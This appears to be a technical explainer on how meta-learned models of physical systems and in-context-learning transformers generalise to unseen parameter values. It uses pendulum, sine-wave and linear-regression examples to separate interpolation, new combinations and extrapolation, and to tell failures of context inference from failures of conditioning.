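# How meta-learned models generalise to unseen parameter values, and where extrapolation from a learned context fails

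## What a context is and what counts as outside the training range

In meta-learning, researchers train one model on many related tasks so that it can learn a new task of the same family from a small amount of data. In physics and engineering, the tasks usually involve one system under different settings, such as a pendulum under different gravity or a drone in different winds. Each setting, together with its data, is called an environment. The environments share a law but differ in a few numbers, called parameters. A meta-learned model likewise has weights that stay the same across environments and a context, which is the information the network uses to distinguish one environment from another.

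Meta-training fits the shared weights on many environments. Adaptation then finds the context of a new environment from a little data, with the weights frozen. The approach is useful only if it also works at parameter values missing from the training environments, and whether it does depends a good deal on where those values lie.

### A pendulum with unknown gravity

A frictionless pendulum one metre long swings according to α″ + g sin α = 0, where α is its angle from the vertical, α″ is the angular acceleration and g is the strength of gravity in metres per second squared. For small swings the period is 2π/√g seconds, which is about 2.0 s on Earth (g = 9.81), 3.3 s on Mars (3.71) and 4.9 s on the Moon (1.62). Someone might have recordings of swings on Earth and Mars, without the values of g, and want a model that also works on the Moon.

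Nzoyem, Barton and Deakin (2024), in *Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems*, use this set-up to show why two obvious approaches work poorly. One is to train a single network on all the recordings to predict how the pendulum's state (angle and angular velocity) changes from its current state. At an angle of 0.3 radians the angular acceleration is −2.90 on Earth and −1.10 on Mars, so the same input has two correct outputs. Training to minimise squared error gives an output near their average, −2.00. A pendulum with that acceleration would have g = 6.76 and a period of 2.4 s, which match neither planet. More recordings do not help, because the conflict is in the data. Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022) found the same problem with a predator–prey model in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*. They mapped the loss around the weights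 of a single context-free network and found no low values there for their environments.

The other approach is to train one network per planet. This removes the conflict, but each network has to learn from its own few recordings that the restoring force follows sin α, and none of them can be used on the Moon, where a new network has to be trained from scratch. Both approaches performed much worse than a shared model with a context in Nzoyem and colleagues' pendulum tests.

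The shared model has the form dx/dt = f(x, c), where x is the state and c the context. For a pendulum with angle α and angular velocity ω, and with g as the context, the correct f returns ω for the rate of change of the angle and −g sin α for the rate of change of the velocity. The network has to learn from data how its output should vary with c, and the data determine this only at the values of c that occur in training. Between and beyond those values, the output depends on how the network happens to continue the pattern.

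Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, give a formal argument for including c in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state. They prove that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if it takes the context as an input. The proof uses a conflict like the one between Earth and Mars. If the best action in some state differs between two contexts, a policy that depends on the state alone must get one of them wrong. When the state reveals the context, however, a policy without a context input can still do well in every context, though they think it unwise to rely on that.

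### Getting a context and using it

The simplest context is a known parameter that the experimenter supplies. Benjamins and colleagues appended such a parameter to the agent's observations. A simulated walker in a fluid of varying viscosity learned faster and ended up performing better with the parameter. But the average score barely changed on a pendulum of varying length, and the agent without the parameter did far better on part of the test set.

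Often nobody knows the parameter's value, or even which parameter is changing, but the context can still be fitted to data. Nzoyem and colleagues start with a vector of zeros, run the frozen network on a short recording from the new environment, and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the network's prediction matches the recording. This takes seconds, after hours of meta-training. The resulting latent context vector has no physical meaning fixed in advance. Their vector for the pendulum had 256 entries, although only one parameter, g, varies, and g need not appear in those entries in any recognisable form.

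The remaining option is to infer the context with a trained network, in one pass and without gradient descent. An encoder reads a few recordings and outputs a context vector. In *Meta-iLaD* (Ye, Piya and colleagues, 2026), a network processes each example recording separately and the model averages the results. The same job can be done without a separate vector by a transformer, a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as words or successive measurements, and updates its representation of each item by mixing in information from the others. Attention is the operation that computes, from the items themselves, how much each one contributes to the mixture. In *Diffusion Sequence Models for Generative In-Context Meta-Learning of Robot Dynamics* (2026), a transformer receives a window of a robot's past commands and measured responses, plus its upcoming commands, and predicts the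 upcoming responses. Solving a new task from examples in the input, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

Inferring a context with an encoder takes less computation than fitting it by gradient descent. Nzoyem, Barton and Deakin (2024) calculate in *Reevaluating Meta-Learning Optimization Algorithms Through Contextual Self-Modulation* that an encoder needs computation proportional to n + m to make m predictions from n examples, and that fitting by H gradient steps multiplies this by H. Kirchmeyer and colleagues nevertheless chose fitting because encoders tend to underfit and need a lot of tuning. Encoders may also fail on test systems outside the training range, because an encoder is itself a trained network and may infer the wrong context from a recording unlike any it had in training. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it uses no second network, but with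 very little data it can find a context that fits the recording and is wrong for everything else.

Once there is a context, it has to act on the shared network somehow. It can go in as an extra input next to the state. It can also change the weights, through a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another. Kirchmeyer and colleagues use a linear one in their method, CoDA:

θₑ = θ_c + W ξₑ

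Here θ_c is the shared weights, ξₑ is the context vector of environment e, and W is a shared matrix that maps the vector to a change in weights. The vector has at most two entries, so each environment's network weights lie on a line or plane through the shared weights, and adaptation requires finding only one or two numbers. In a transformer, the context enters through attention to the examples.

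The choice of route can determine in advance what happens outside the training range. *Bifurcations from Weight Space* (Göbel and Cheng, 2026) describes PHLieNet, a hypernetwork that places learned vectors at fixed parameter values within the training range and blends the ones near the requested value. Beyond the outermost vector, the blend stops changing. A pendulum model built this way, with its lowest vector at g = 2, would use roughly the g = 2 network for the Moon and so predict a period of 4.4 s instead of the true 4.9 s.

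### Four ways for a test system to be new

With one parameter, it is easy to tell interpolation from extrapolation. The pendulum experiments of Nzoyem and colleagues covered values of gravity, g, from 2 to 24. A test on Mars is interpolation because its gravity falls inside that range, while a test on the Moon, where g is 1.62, is extrapolation. Papers in this area often call both "out-of-distribution". *Neural Context Flows* uses the term for any environment met during adaptation, whether its parameters lie inside the range or beyond it. An out-of-distribution score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

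With two parameters, a test can differ from training in more ways. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent whose training environments vary either friction, from 0.5 to 1 with gravity at 1, or gravity, from 0.5 to 1 with friction at 1. On a graph, these environments form two line segments that meet at (1, 1). A test on one of the segments is interpolation. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 is a new combination, because the agent has trained on each value but never on both together. A test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation.

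The usual way to define "inside" precisely is with the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, like the area within a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. In the friction and gravity example, the hull is the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), and it contains only points where the two values add up to at least 1.5. The survey uses the hull to define new combinations, but its two examples, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), both lie outside the triangle. They lie inside the square that the two separate ranges span. The point (0.9, 0.9) is also a new combination, but it lies inside the hull. So a test labelled a "new combination" may or may not be surrounded by training data.

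The survey ranks these cases by expected difficulty, based on judgement rather than measurement. It expects interpolation along an ordered quantity to be easiest, followed by unseen combinations of separate categories, then extrapolation along an ordered quantity. Recent results suggest that models can handle new combinations when given enough examples. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained a world model (a network that predicts what will follow an agent's action) on environments that each had one altered mechanism. On unseen pairs of mechanisms, its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no examples in the context to 69.3% with 256. In a related test with an unfamiliar rule about gates, more examples raised overall accuracy but lowered it on moves that the gate should have blocked, where the model often predicted that the agent would pass through.

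The fourth kind of novelty concerns a system's behaviour. An attractor is the set of states that a system settles into in the long run. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and that resting state is its attractor. Other systems settle into a repeating cycle or into chaos. A bifurcation is a parameter value at which the long-run behaviour changes in kind. For example, when a microphone stands near its own loudspeaker, the room stays quiet between words at low amplifier settings, but past a certain setting the loudspeaker howls. The range of parameter values on either side of a bifurcation is called a regime.

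The frictionless pendulum has no attractor, since it swings for ever at whatever height it started, and it crosses no bifurcation as gravity falls from its value on Mars to its value on the Moon. The Moon is outside the hull but in the same regime, where only the period changes. A bifurcation can also lie inside the hull. The Brusselator, a textbook model of an oscillating chemical reaction, has two parameters, a and b, and Göbel and Cheng give the boundary at which oscillation begins as b = 1 + a². The reaction settles down both at a = 0.5, b = 1.2 and at a = 2, b = 4.8. Halfway between them, at a = 1.25 and b = 3.0, the boundary is at b = 2.56 and the reaction oscillates. If a model were trained on only the first two environments, the midpoint between them would be in a regime absent from its training data.

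Success inside one regime is therefore weak evidence of success in another. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) points out that a model can generalise across a family of solutions without recovering the changes of regime. It cites work in which some models that take the parameter as an input extrapolated past a tipping point, and others failed to predict a collapse that was absent from their data. The successes include reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with only the output layer trained. Chen and Inubushi say in *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (2026) that it is not yet understood how training on one side of a bifurcation lets such a network reconstruct the dynamics on the other.

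To observe a model's long-run behaviour, one has to use closed-loop prediction, in which the model takes each state it predicts as its next input. Errors build up as it runs. A pendulum model whose period is 1% off is very accurate one step ahead, but after fifty swings it is half a period out, with the predicted bob on the left when the real one is on the right.

### When nearly everything is extrapolation

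The hull works well as a yardstick for one or two parameters but less well as their number grows. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) trained agents on contexts between −5 and 5 and tested them between −10 and 10. The training range covers half of the test range with one context variable and a quarter with two, and it would cover about 3% with five. With many variables, an average score over the whole test range mostly measures extrapolation, even though the range of each variable is the same.

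Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new points in high dimensions almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training data. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the old ones only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is some eleven trillion at d = 100. Real data behave similarly. They took the internal representation that a trained image classifier computes, kept 30 of its 512 dimensions, and found that only about 1% of the test images from ImageNet, a standard image collection, lay inside the hull of the training images. Yet image classifiers work well on such test sets, so they conclude that lying outside the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will do.

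That conclusion holds for images, but for physical parameters much depends on which space the hull is drawn in. Nzoyem and colleagues trained on a predator–prey system with nine environments and two varying coefficients, and gave each environment a context vector of 1,024 numbers. "Inside the training range" has a clear meaning in the plane of the two coefficients but almost none in the space of context vectors, because nine points span at most eight of the 1,024 dimensions and a newly fitted vector will almost never fall inside their hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that the hull test is useless once dimensions outnumber data points.

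The same test case can be interpolation in the space of physical parameters and extrapolation in the space of learned contexts, even when both spaces have few dimensions. Suppose a pendulum model learns the pair (g, g²) as its context, where g is gravitational acceleration. These pairs lie on a parabola, and no point on a parabola lies inside the convex hull of other points on it. Mars would therefore count as extrapolation in context space, even if its g lies between trained values. The terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" are thus most useful when they refer to the physical parameters, provided there are few of them and the experimenter knows their values.

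### Wrong context or wrong use of it

When a model fails on a new system, the fault can lie in either of two places. In an inference failure, the model settles on a context that does not describe the test system. In a conditioning failure, the network behaves wrongly even with the right context, or with the one that fits best. Write E(c) for the model's error on the test system when it runs with context c, ĉ for the context that adaptation found, and c* for the context with the lowest error. Then

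E(ĉ) = E(c*) + [E(ĉ) − E(c*)]

The bracketed term is the error added by poor inference. If E(c*) is much larger than the model's error inside the training range, the network cannot represent the new system under any context, which is a conditioning failure.

The formula also gives a test for the source of an error, which is to supply the true context, or the best one fitted to plenty of data from the test system, and see whether the error remains. For example, a pendulum model tested on the Moon might have an encoder that estimates g as 2 m/s² because its training data contained no swings this slow. If the error disappears when the experimenter enters the true value of 1.62, the encoder caused it, not the shared network. If the model still predicts a period of 4.4 s, better inference would not have helped.

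Ye and colleagues ran a version of this test on image sequences of a pendulum with friction and an external force. With the context inferred from a few example recordings, the error was 0.349 inside the training range and 0.616 outside it. A variant that received the true parameter values scored 0.323 and 0.506. The error therefore rose by 0.267 with inferred contexts and by 0.183 with true ones, so roughly two thirds of the increase remained when there was nothing left to infer. The inferred contexts also still correlated strongly with the true parameters outside the range, at 0.96 against 0.98 inside. Both results suggest that conditioning is the larger problem. The comparison is imperfect because the variant with true parameters was a separately trained network, and Ye and colleagues stress how close the two versions come to each other.

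A model that receives its parameters directly doesn't have to infer them, so it can fail only in how it uses them. Thapar and Gupta (2026), in *Machine Learning Hamiltonian Dynamical Systems with Sparse and Noisy Data*, trained small networks on a pair of coupled oscillators at sixteen settings of two parameters, each between 0.2 and 0.8. With noise-free training data, the energy of the predicted motion was off by about 0.19% on average at unseen settings within that square. Predictions outside the square were markedly worse, and there the random starting weights could change the result, though they hardly mattered inside it.

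The likely reason is that the training data don't determine what happens outside the training range. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) trained ten networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on noiseless data from a single function. All ten matched the function in the training region but disagreed outside it, and the paper concludes that such a model gives no grounds for expecting generalisation. Building in more structure can remove the ambiguity. If a pendulum model's acceleration is forced to be proportional to c, then data from one known gravity fix its behaviour at every other, including the Moon's. But a model can be fully determined by the data and still be wrong. In the paper's example, a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic curve goes wrong as soon as it leaves the range of the data.

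Revealing the true context can also be a misleading test of how well a model infers it. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much knowing the hidden wind in a grid world improves predictions of an agent's next position. Averaged evenly over the interior of the grid, the gain was 0.871 nats (a unit of information). Over the states the agent actually visited it was only 0.077, mostly because once the agent has drifted towards one wall, one can already tell the wind direction from its position. Moving the agent to a random place every two steps raised the gain to 0.723. If supplying the true context changes little, the model may have inferred it well, or the test may have left almost nothing to infer. The same problem arises with the pendulum near the bottom of its swing, where −g sin α is close to zero on every planet,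 so one-step predictions would look equally good with almost any value of g.

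## Sine waves with unseen combinations of amplitude and phase

The standard test problem in meta-learning is simpler than a pendulum. Each environment is a sine wave

y = A sin(x + φ)

with its own amplitude A, which sets its height, and phase φ, which shifts it sideways. The model receives five or ten points from a new wave and has to predict the rest of the curve. Researchers usually draw A between 0.1 and 5 and φ between 0 and π. With only two parameters and a known formula, one can work out on paper which models will extrapolate and which have no reason to.

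### Two curves that make up every wave

The angle-addition formula from trigonometry splits the wave into two parts:

A sin(x + φ) = (A cos φ) sin x + (A sin φ) cos x

Every wave in the family is a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, and the waves differ only in the weights. A model that is linear in a two-dimensional context has the form f(x, c) = c₁g₁(x) + c₂g₂(x), where a network learns the curves g₁ and g₂ and each wave has its own context (c₁, c₂). If the model fits two training waves exactly, say sin x and cos x, then g₁ and g₂ must be weighted sums of those two waves. Every other wave, whatever its amplitude or phase, then has a context that reproduces it.

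Suppose the training waves had amplitudes up to 5 and the test wave has A = 8 and φ = 30°. The test wave passes through y = 4 at x = 0 and y = 6.93 at x = π/2. If g₁ is sin x and g₂ is cos x, the first point gives c₂ = 4 and the second gives c₁ = 6.93. At x = 2 the model predicts 6.93 × 0.909 − 4 × 0.416 = 4.64, which is the true value. Noise in the two points would cause no more error here than on a wave of amplitude 2.

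A network that takes the true A and φ as extra inputs has no such guarantee. It has to learn from examples that its output should grow in proportion to A, and the examples stop at A = 5. At A = 5, the correct output for φ = 30° and x = 2 is 2.90. If the network's units level off for large inputs, it may still predict about 2.90 at A = 8.

The linear model also fails when the test wave is sin 2x, and this is purely a conditioning failure. No mixture of sin x and cos x comes close to sin 2x, and over a full period the best mixture is zero everywhere.

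A method whose form allows exact extrapolation may still do poorly in practice. Three well-known methods differ in what they adapt to a new wave. MAML adjusts all the network's weights by a few gradient steps from a learned starting point. CAVIA fits a small context vector, which is fed to the network as extra inputs. ANIL adjusts only the output layer, so it is linear in what it adapts and could in principle extrapolate exactly. Yet CAVIA beat ANIL in the experiments in *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025). The networks had 40 units in the last hidden layer, so ANIL had to set about 40 output weights from ten points, when a wave needs only two. Many settings of those weights fit all ten points, and most of them are wrong elsewhere, which probably explains the result.

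Even interpolation takes many training waves. Nzoyem and colleagues compared several methods on waves drawn from the same ranges in training and testing. A model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of about 4.25. After training on 250 waves, MAML had an error of 1.98 with one gradient step, and CAVIA had 0.42 with five. FlashCAVIA, their reworked version of CAVIA, reached 0.004 with a hundred steps. Their Neural Context Flow had an error of 0.022 on the training waves but 0.46 on new ones, which fell to 0.047 when they trained on 12,500 waves.

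### One context for each factor

Kim and colleagues tested new combinations by dividing the amplitude and phase ranges into five intervals each, which gives 25 combinations, and removing 10, 15 or 20 of these (40, 60 or 80%) from training. They tested on the full range. Their method, DMCM, gives each wave one context vector for amplitude and another for phase, with three numbers in each, while CAVIA had a single vector of six. Successive training waves differ in only one factor, and DMCM updates only that factor's vector.

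With all 25 combinations in training and ten points per wave, CAVIA did best. When some combinations were removed, CAVIA's loss became unstable, while DMCM's was lower and varied less across 30 random choices of which combinations to remove. Kim and colleagues show these losses only in plots and don't give the numbers. With five points per wave, the two methods performed about equally. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough data from each wave to separate amplitude and phase.

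The three removal levels test somewhat different things. If the removed combinations are chosen at random, then with 10 gone, every amplitude interval and every phase interval almost always remains somewhere in the training data, so the test is mostly about new combinations. With 15 gone, about half of the possible choices remove some interval entirely. With 20 gone, nearly all of them do, since only 120 of the 53,130 ways to keep five combinations cover all ten intervals. Much of the 80% test therefore uses amplitudes or phases that were absent from training, either in a gap between training intervals or beyond their outer edge. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) raises the more general problem that unseen combinations can differ from the training data by an unknown amount.

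Separate contexts also let the model predict a wave without any data from it, by combining the amplitude vector from a wave with the right amplitude and the phase vector from a wave with the right phase. The error was 0.188 for these recombined waves, against 0.058 for waves the model had adapted to directly. Most of the extra error came from phase vectors fitted to waves with very low amplitudes. A wave of amplitude 0.1 stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so a wrong phase hardly changes the fit, and the error shows only when the phase vector is used for a wave with a high amplitude. When Kim and colleagues left out amplitudes below 1.5, the error for recombined waves fell to 0.089.

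To handle unseen combinations, a network with a split context also has to practise on combinations of context vectors that it did not fit together. Kim and colleagues added a training step for this. With three factors (amplitude, phase and vertical offset), the error of recombined predictions was 0.069 with this step and 3.66 without it.

DMCM needs someone to decide what the factors are and to label every training wave with the factor that has changed since the last one, though not with the factor's numerical value. On the full range, DMCM was less accurate than CAVIA, with an error of 0.0225 against 0.0135. When a tenth of the waves were mislabelled, the errors rose to 0.048 and 0.027, and when a fifth were mislabelled, they rose to 0.063 and 0.047. In the three-factor version, three vectors worked best when half of each factor's range was missing from training. A fourth, redundant vector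 made training less stable, and leaving out the phase vector ruined the predictions.

Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to a four-legged robot, with one context for the terrain and one for the robot's own properties, such as its payload. They tested it on real 17 cm stairs with a 1.5 kg load and weakened joint control, taking the terrain context from simulated stairs and the robot context from 20 seconds of walking on flat ground. The robot succeeded in four of five attempts. A controller with a single context failed all five, whichever of the two recordings supplied that context, and a controller with no context succeeded twice. A context that is wrong about half of the situation can thus be worse than none, though five trials are very few. DMCM's controller still extrapolated poorly. In simulation it succeeded in 1,892 of 2,000 runs on the steepest stairs of its training range, but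 in only 281 of 2,000 on terrain with unfamiliar height variations, where the single-context controller succeeded in 149.

### Which combinations must appear in training

The sine wave is an easy case because its two parts simply add up in the output. In many models the context mixes weights inside the network, where a nonlinear step follows, and it is then less obvious when new combinations will work. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, answer this for hypernetworks of the form

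W(z) = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

Each module Θ is a set of weights, and the context z determines how strongly each module contributes. CoDA, from the previous section, has the same form plus a fixed shared term. A "student" network learns from the inputs and outputs of a "teacher" network that has the same design and known modules. The student never receives z, so it has to fit its own version for each task.

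Every module must appear in at least one training task, and the modules must also be linked, so that one can get from any module to any other through training tasks that share a module. With six modules, training on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6 covers every module, but a student that fits all four pairs perfectly can still fail on the new pair 1–6. Adding the pair 3–4 links the first three modules to the last three and fixes this.

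A student network can fail on unseen combinations of modules because a network's hidden units can be listed in any order without changing its output. Suppose the teacher has two hidden units whose outputs it adds together. Each unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. At some input, module 1 contributes 1 to the first unit and −1 to the second, and module 2 contributes −1 and 1. A student that was never trained on both modules together may have stored module 2 the other way round, as 1 and −1. Both networks output 1 on either module alone, so the training data cannot reveal the mistake. With both modules active, the teacher's units receive 0 and 0 and it outputs 0, while the student's receive 2 and −2 and it outputs 2.

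The student must also not be too large. With as many modules as training tasks, it could store each task separately without learning what the tasks share. Extra hidden units can also cause errors on unseen combinations of modules. Schug and colleagues construct a student with three hidden units that copies a one-unit teacher perfectly on modules 1 and 2 together and on modules 2 and 3 together, but not when all three are active.

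Schug and colleagues prove that the student solves every combination of modules if the modules are covered and linked, the student is the same size as the teacher, and it fits the training tasks exactly. The proof also assumes unlimited data from each task and some technical conditions. For pairs, three tasks from each linked pair are enough, so in the example above, training on 15 tasks is enough to solve all combinations of six modules at all strengths. The student recovers linear mixtures of the true modules, up to the order and sign of the hidden units. The mixing doesn't matter because the fitted context undoes it, just as any two independent mixtures of sin x and cos x work equally well for representing sine waves.

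In experiments with limited data, Schug and colleagues held out a quarter of the module combinations. The figures below are accuracies in per cent for eight modules. Tasks either combined up to two modules or used only one, in which case nothing links the modules.

| Model | Up to two modules: training | Up to two modules: held out | One module: training | One module: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
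| Nonlinear hypernetwork | 97 | 96 | 96 | 27 |
| Linear hypernetwork | 90 | 87 | 88 | 27 |
| ANIL | 60 | 60 | 66 | 56 |
| MAML | 61 | 61 | 65 | 47 |

The hypernetworks perform far better when the conditions hold and far worse when they don't, and training accuracy doesn't show which will happen. ANIL and MAML vary less because they never capture the modular structure. The ranking depends on the problem, though, because ANIL's way of combining parts suits sine waves, whose parts add in the output, but not modules whose weights add inside the network.

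Combining more modules than in training remained difficult even for hypernetworks. When there were four modules and training tasks combined at most two, the nonlinear hypernetwork scored 91% on held-out combinations overall but 68% on those with up to four. Taking more gradient steps to fit the context only partly helped.

The linking condition also applies to the sine experiment if each amplitude interval and each phase interval is treated as a module. Linking ten intervals takes at least nine combinations, but the 80% test leaves only five for training. Any generalisation DMCM achieved there must therefore come partly from the similarity between waves with neighbouring amplitudes and phases, a similarity that separate modules lack.

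### Larger networks and more varied data

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) tests whether a network needs a modular design by training ordinary fully connected networks on tasks from a teacher hypernetwork. Each network receives the input and a description of the task. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks explained practically all of the variance on unseen combinations when the description listed the modules directly, and 97% when it consisted only of examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The paper also proves that such a network can approximate all the combinations with a number of units that grows linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many.

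Larger models did better here, whereas Schug and colleagues found that students with more than about eight times the teacher's hidden units and twice its modules recovered the modules less well. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the harm from extra size appeared when modules were either on or off and vanished when their strengths varied continuously. Redhardt and colleagues used graded strengths, from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a great many tasks.

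Scaling up doesn't remove the conditions on training coverage. The proof that modules must be linked originally covered hypernetworks, and Redhardt and colleagues extend it to any kind of student. In their experiments, a missing link or module lowered performance on new combinations. Having a few very rare modules also lowered performance, but having a few very common ones did not.

Results on images are similar. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 27 to 95% on unseen combinations of visual concepts. Training on a wider variety of concepts and combinations fixed this, but adding more data of the same kind did not. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) studies tasks made of T steps with D options for each. Ten options and five steps give 100,000 possible tasks, yet the number of training tasks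 needed grows only roughly in proportion to D. A deliberately bad choice of training tasks can still prevent generalisation.

A network can extrapolate much further when its architecture matches the structure of the problem. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) considers functions that transform two inputs separately, add the results and transform the sum. A network with a separate block for each input generalised far outside its training range. When the target was a Gaussian bell, the blocks had learned the quadratic functions in its exponent. As with the sine wave, the network had learned the components that make up the whole family of functions.

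### When the network ignores its context

A network can receive the right context and still not use it. Redhardt and colleagues found that the list of active modules could no longer be decoded from the deeper layers of networks that failed on new combinations, even though those networks had received the list as input.

A network may also ignore its context because it never needed one in training. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) examines this failure, which arises when a single function can solve all the training tasks. The standard sine problem avoids this because different waves require different outputs at the same x. But if every training wave came with a serial number as an extra input, the network could memorise that number 7 has amplitude 2.1 and number 8 has amplitude 0.4, and ignore the example points. It would still predict fresh points on the training waves very well,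 so the usual check for overfitting would not detect the problem. It would fail on a new wave, because it would not recognise the serial number and would ignore the ten points that should identify the wave.

The proposed remedy is a penalty on the information that the shared weights hold about individual tasks. Memorising the list of amplitudes then incurs a larger penalty than inferring the amplitude from the examples. The penalty works with both MAML and models that infer the context with an encoder, but its strength needs tuning because too strong a penalty also stops the network from learning what the tasks share.

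*Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) proposes a different penalty for the same problem, which it illustrates with image classification in which each class always has the same label. The penalty pushes the contexts of different tasks apart during training. The model computes each context from a task's examples, so it has to use the examples to some extent to keep the contexts apart. But contexts can be far apart without being correct, and the network that receives them may still make little use of them.

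A direct check is to give the model example points from a different wave and see whether its predictions change. If they don't, it is ignoring the context. Physical systems can allow the same shortcut even without a serial number. In Smirnov and colleagues' windy grid world, an agent's position often reveals the wind, so a network could predict well while barely using its context, then fail when the agent starts somewhere else.

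## Linear regression learned from examples in the prompt

The models in the sine experiments mostly found their contexts by gradient descent. A transformer can instead infer the context from examples in its input, and linear regression is the simplest problem for studying how far that inference reaches. Each task has a hidden vector w, and each example pairs a list of numbers x with an output

y = w·x + noise

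where w·x means multiplying each entry of x by the matching entry of w and adding up the products. A prompt consists of several such pairs followed by one more x, and the transformer has to predict the y that goes with it. The next prompt has a different w. The context is therefore w, although papers on the subject usually use the word for the examples in the prompt. (The examples can also be successive states of a dynamical system, such as the logistic map.)

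Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on noise-free linear regression with 20-dimensional inputs, drawing a fresh w for each of 32 million prompts. On new tasks it came close to least squares, the standard method that picks the w with the smallest squared error on the examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. Least squares reaches zero after 20 because 20 examples determine the 20 entries of w. The best match among the 32 million training vectors would still have left an error of about 0.2, so the transformer cannot have been looking up a stored w.

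Linear regression is also useful for research because, for many distributions of tasks, researchers can write down the best possible predictor and check whether a trained transformer behaves like it.

### Why the best predictor for the training tasks cannot leave them

Training pushes a transformer towards the lowest average squared error on its training tasks. The predictor that reaches this minimum uses Bayes' rule. It starts from the distribution of training tasks, called the prior, and weights each task by how well it fits the examples. Its estimate of w is the weighted average of the tasks' vectors, called the posterior mean.

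Suppose that w is a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and that the noise has variance 1. The prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 3. The noise must have been 2 if w is +1, or 4 if w is −1. Under a normal distribution, noise of 2 is e⁶ (about 403) times as likely as noise of 4. The probability that w is +1 is therefore about 403/404, and the posterior mean is about 0.995, whereas least squares estimates w as 3.

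More examples do not help. If the true w is 3 and the prompt has ten examples with x = 1 and an average y of 3, least squares still gives 3, while the posterior mean moves from 0.995 to 1 and stops there. The posterior mean is also wrong for a task between the training tasks. If the true w is 0.5 and ten examples average 0.5, the posterior mean is 0.9999.

The same reasoning applies to any set of training tasks. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the posterior mean lies in the convex hull of the training vectors, whatever the examples show. A transformer that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore have an inference failure on every task outside the hull. A transformer can extrapolate only if its training loss is above the minimum.

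The outcome depends on the prior. If the tasks come from a normal distribution centred on zero with variance 1 in every direction, the best predictor is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls its estimate slightly towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is the table of inputs, y the list of outputs, σ² the noise variance and I the identity matrix. In the example, ridge regression gives 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5 after one observation and 30/11 = 2.73 after ten. The estimate can approach any w, because a normal prior assigns nonzero density to every value.

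### How many training tasks are enough

A transformer trained on a finite list of tasks could end up near either predictor. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which one it resembles. They drew a fixed list of vectors w from an 8-dimensional normal distribution and trained transformers on those tasks only, with fresh inputs and noise in every prompt. Each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. The Bayesian predictor for such a list is

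ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²)

where M is the number of training tasks and Sᵢ is the total squared error that task i makes on the examples. Raventós and colleagues then tested the transformers on new vectors from the same normal distribution, for which ridge regression is optimal.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely followed the Bayesian predictor, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression, and it did so with far fewer tasks than the Bayesian predictor needed. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression even on vectors halfway between two training vectors, where the Bayesian predictor still did poorly.

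With fewer than about 16,000 training tasks, training on more prompts per task moved the transformer towards the Bayesian predictor, as expected, since that predictor minimises the training loss. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and extra training moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though ridge regression has a higher training loss. Raventós and colleagues call this point the task diversity threshold. For a smaller transformer with four layers instead of eight, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

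The threshold grew slowly with the dimension of the problem, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the task space densely grows exponentially with the dimension, so the transformers were not relying on dense coverage alone. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more tasks.

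These tests mostly measure interpolation, because the new vectors came from the same distribution as the training vectors and, when the training list is long, most of them lie among the vectors on it. The tests show that a transformer can solve tasks that weren't on its training list, but not that it can solve tasks outside the region the list was drawn from.

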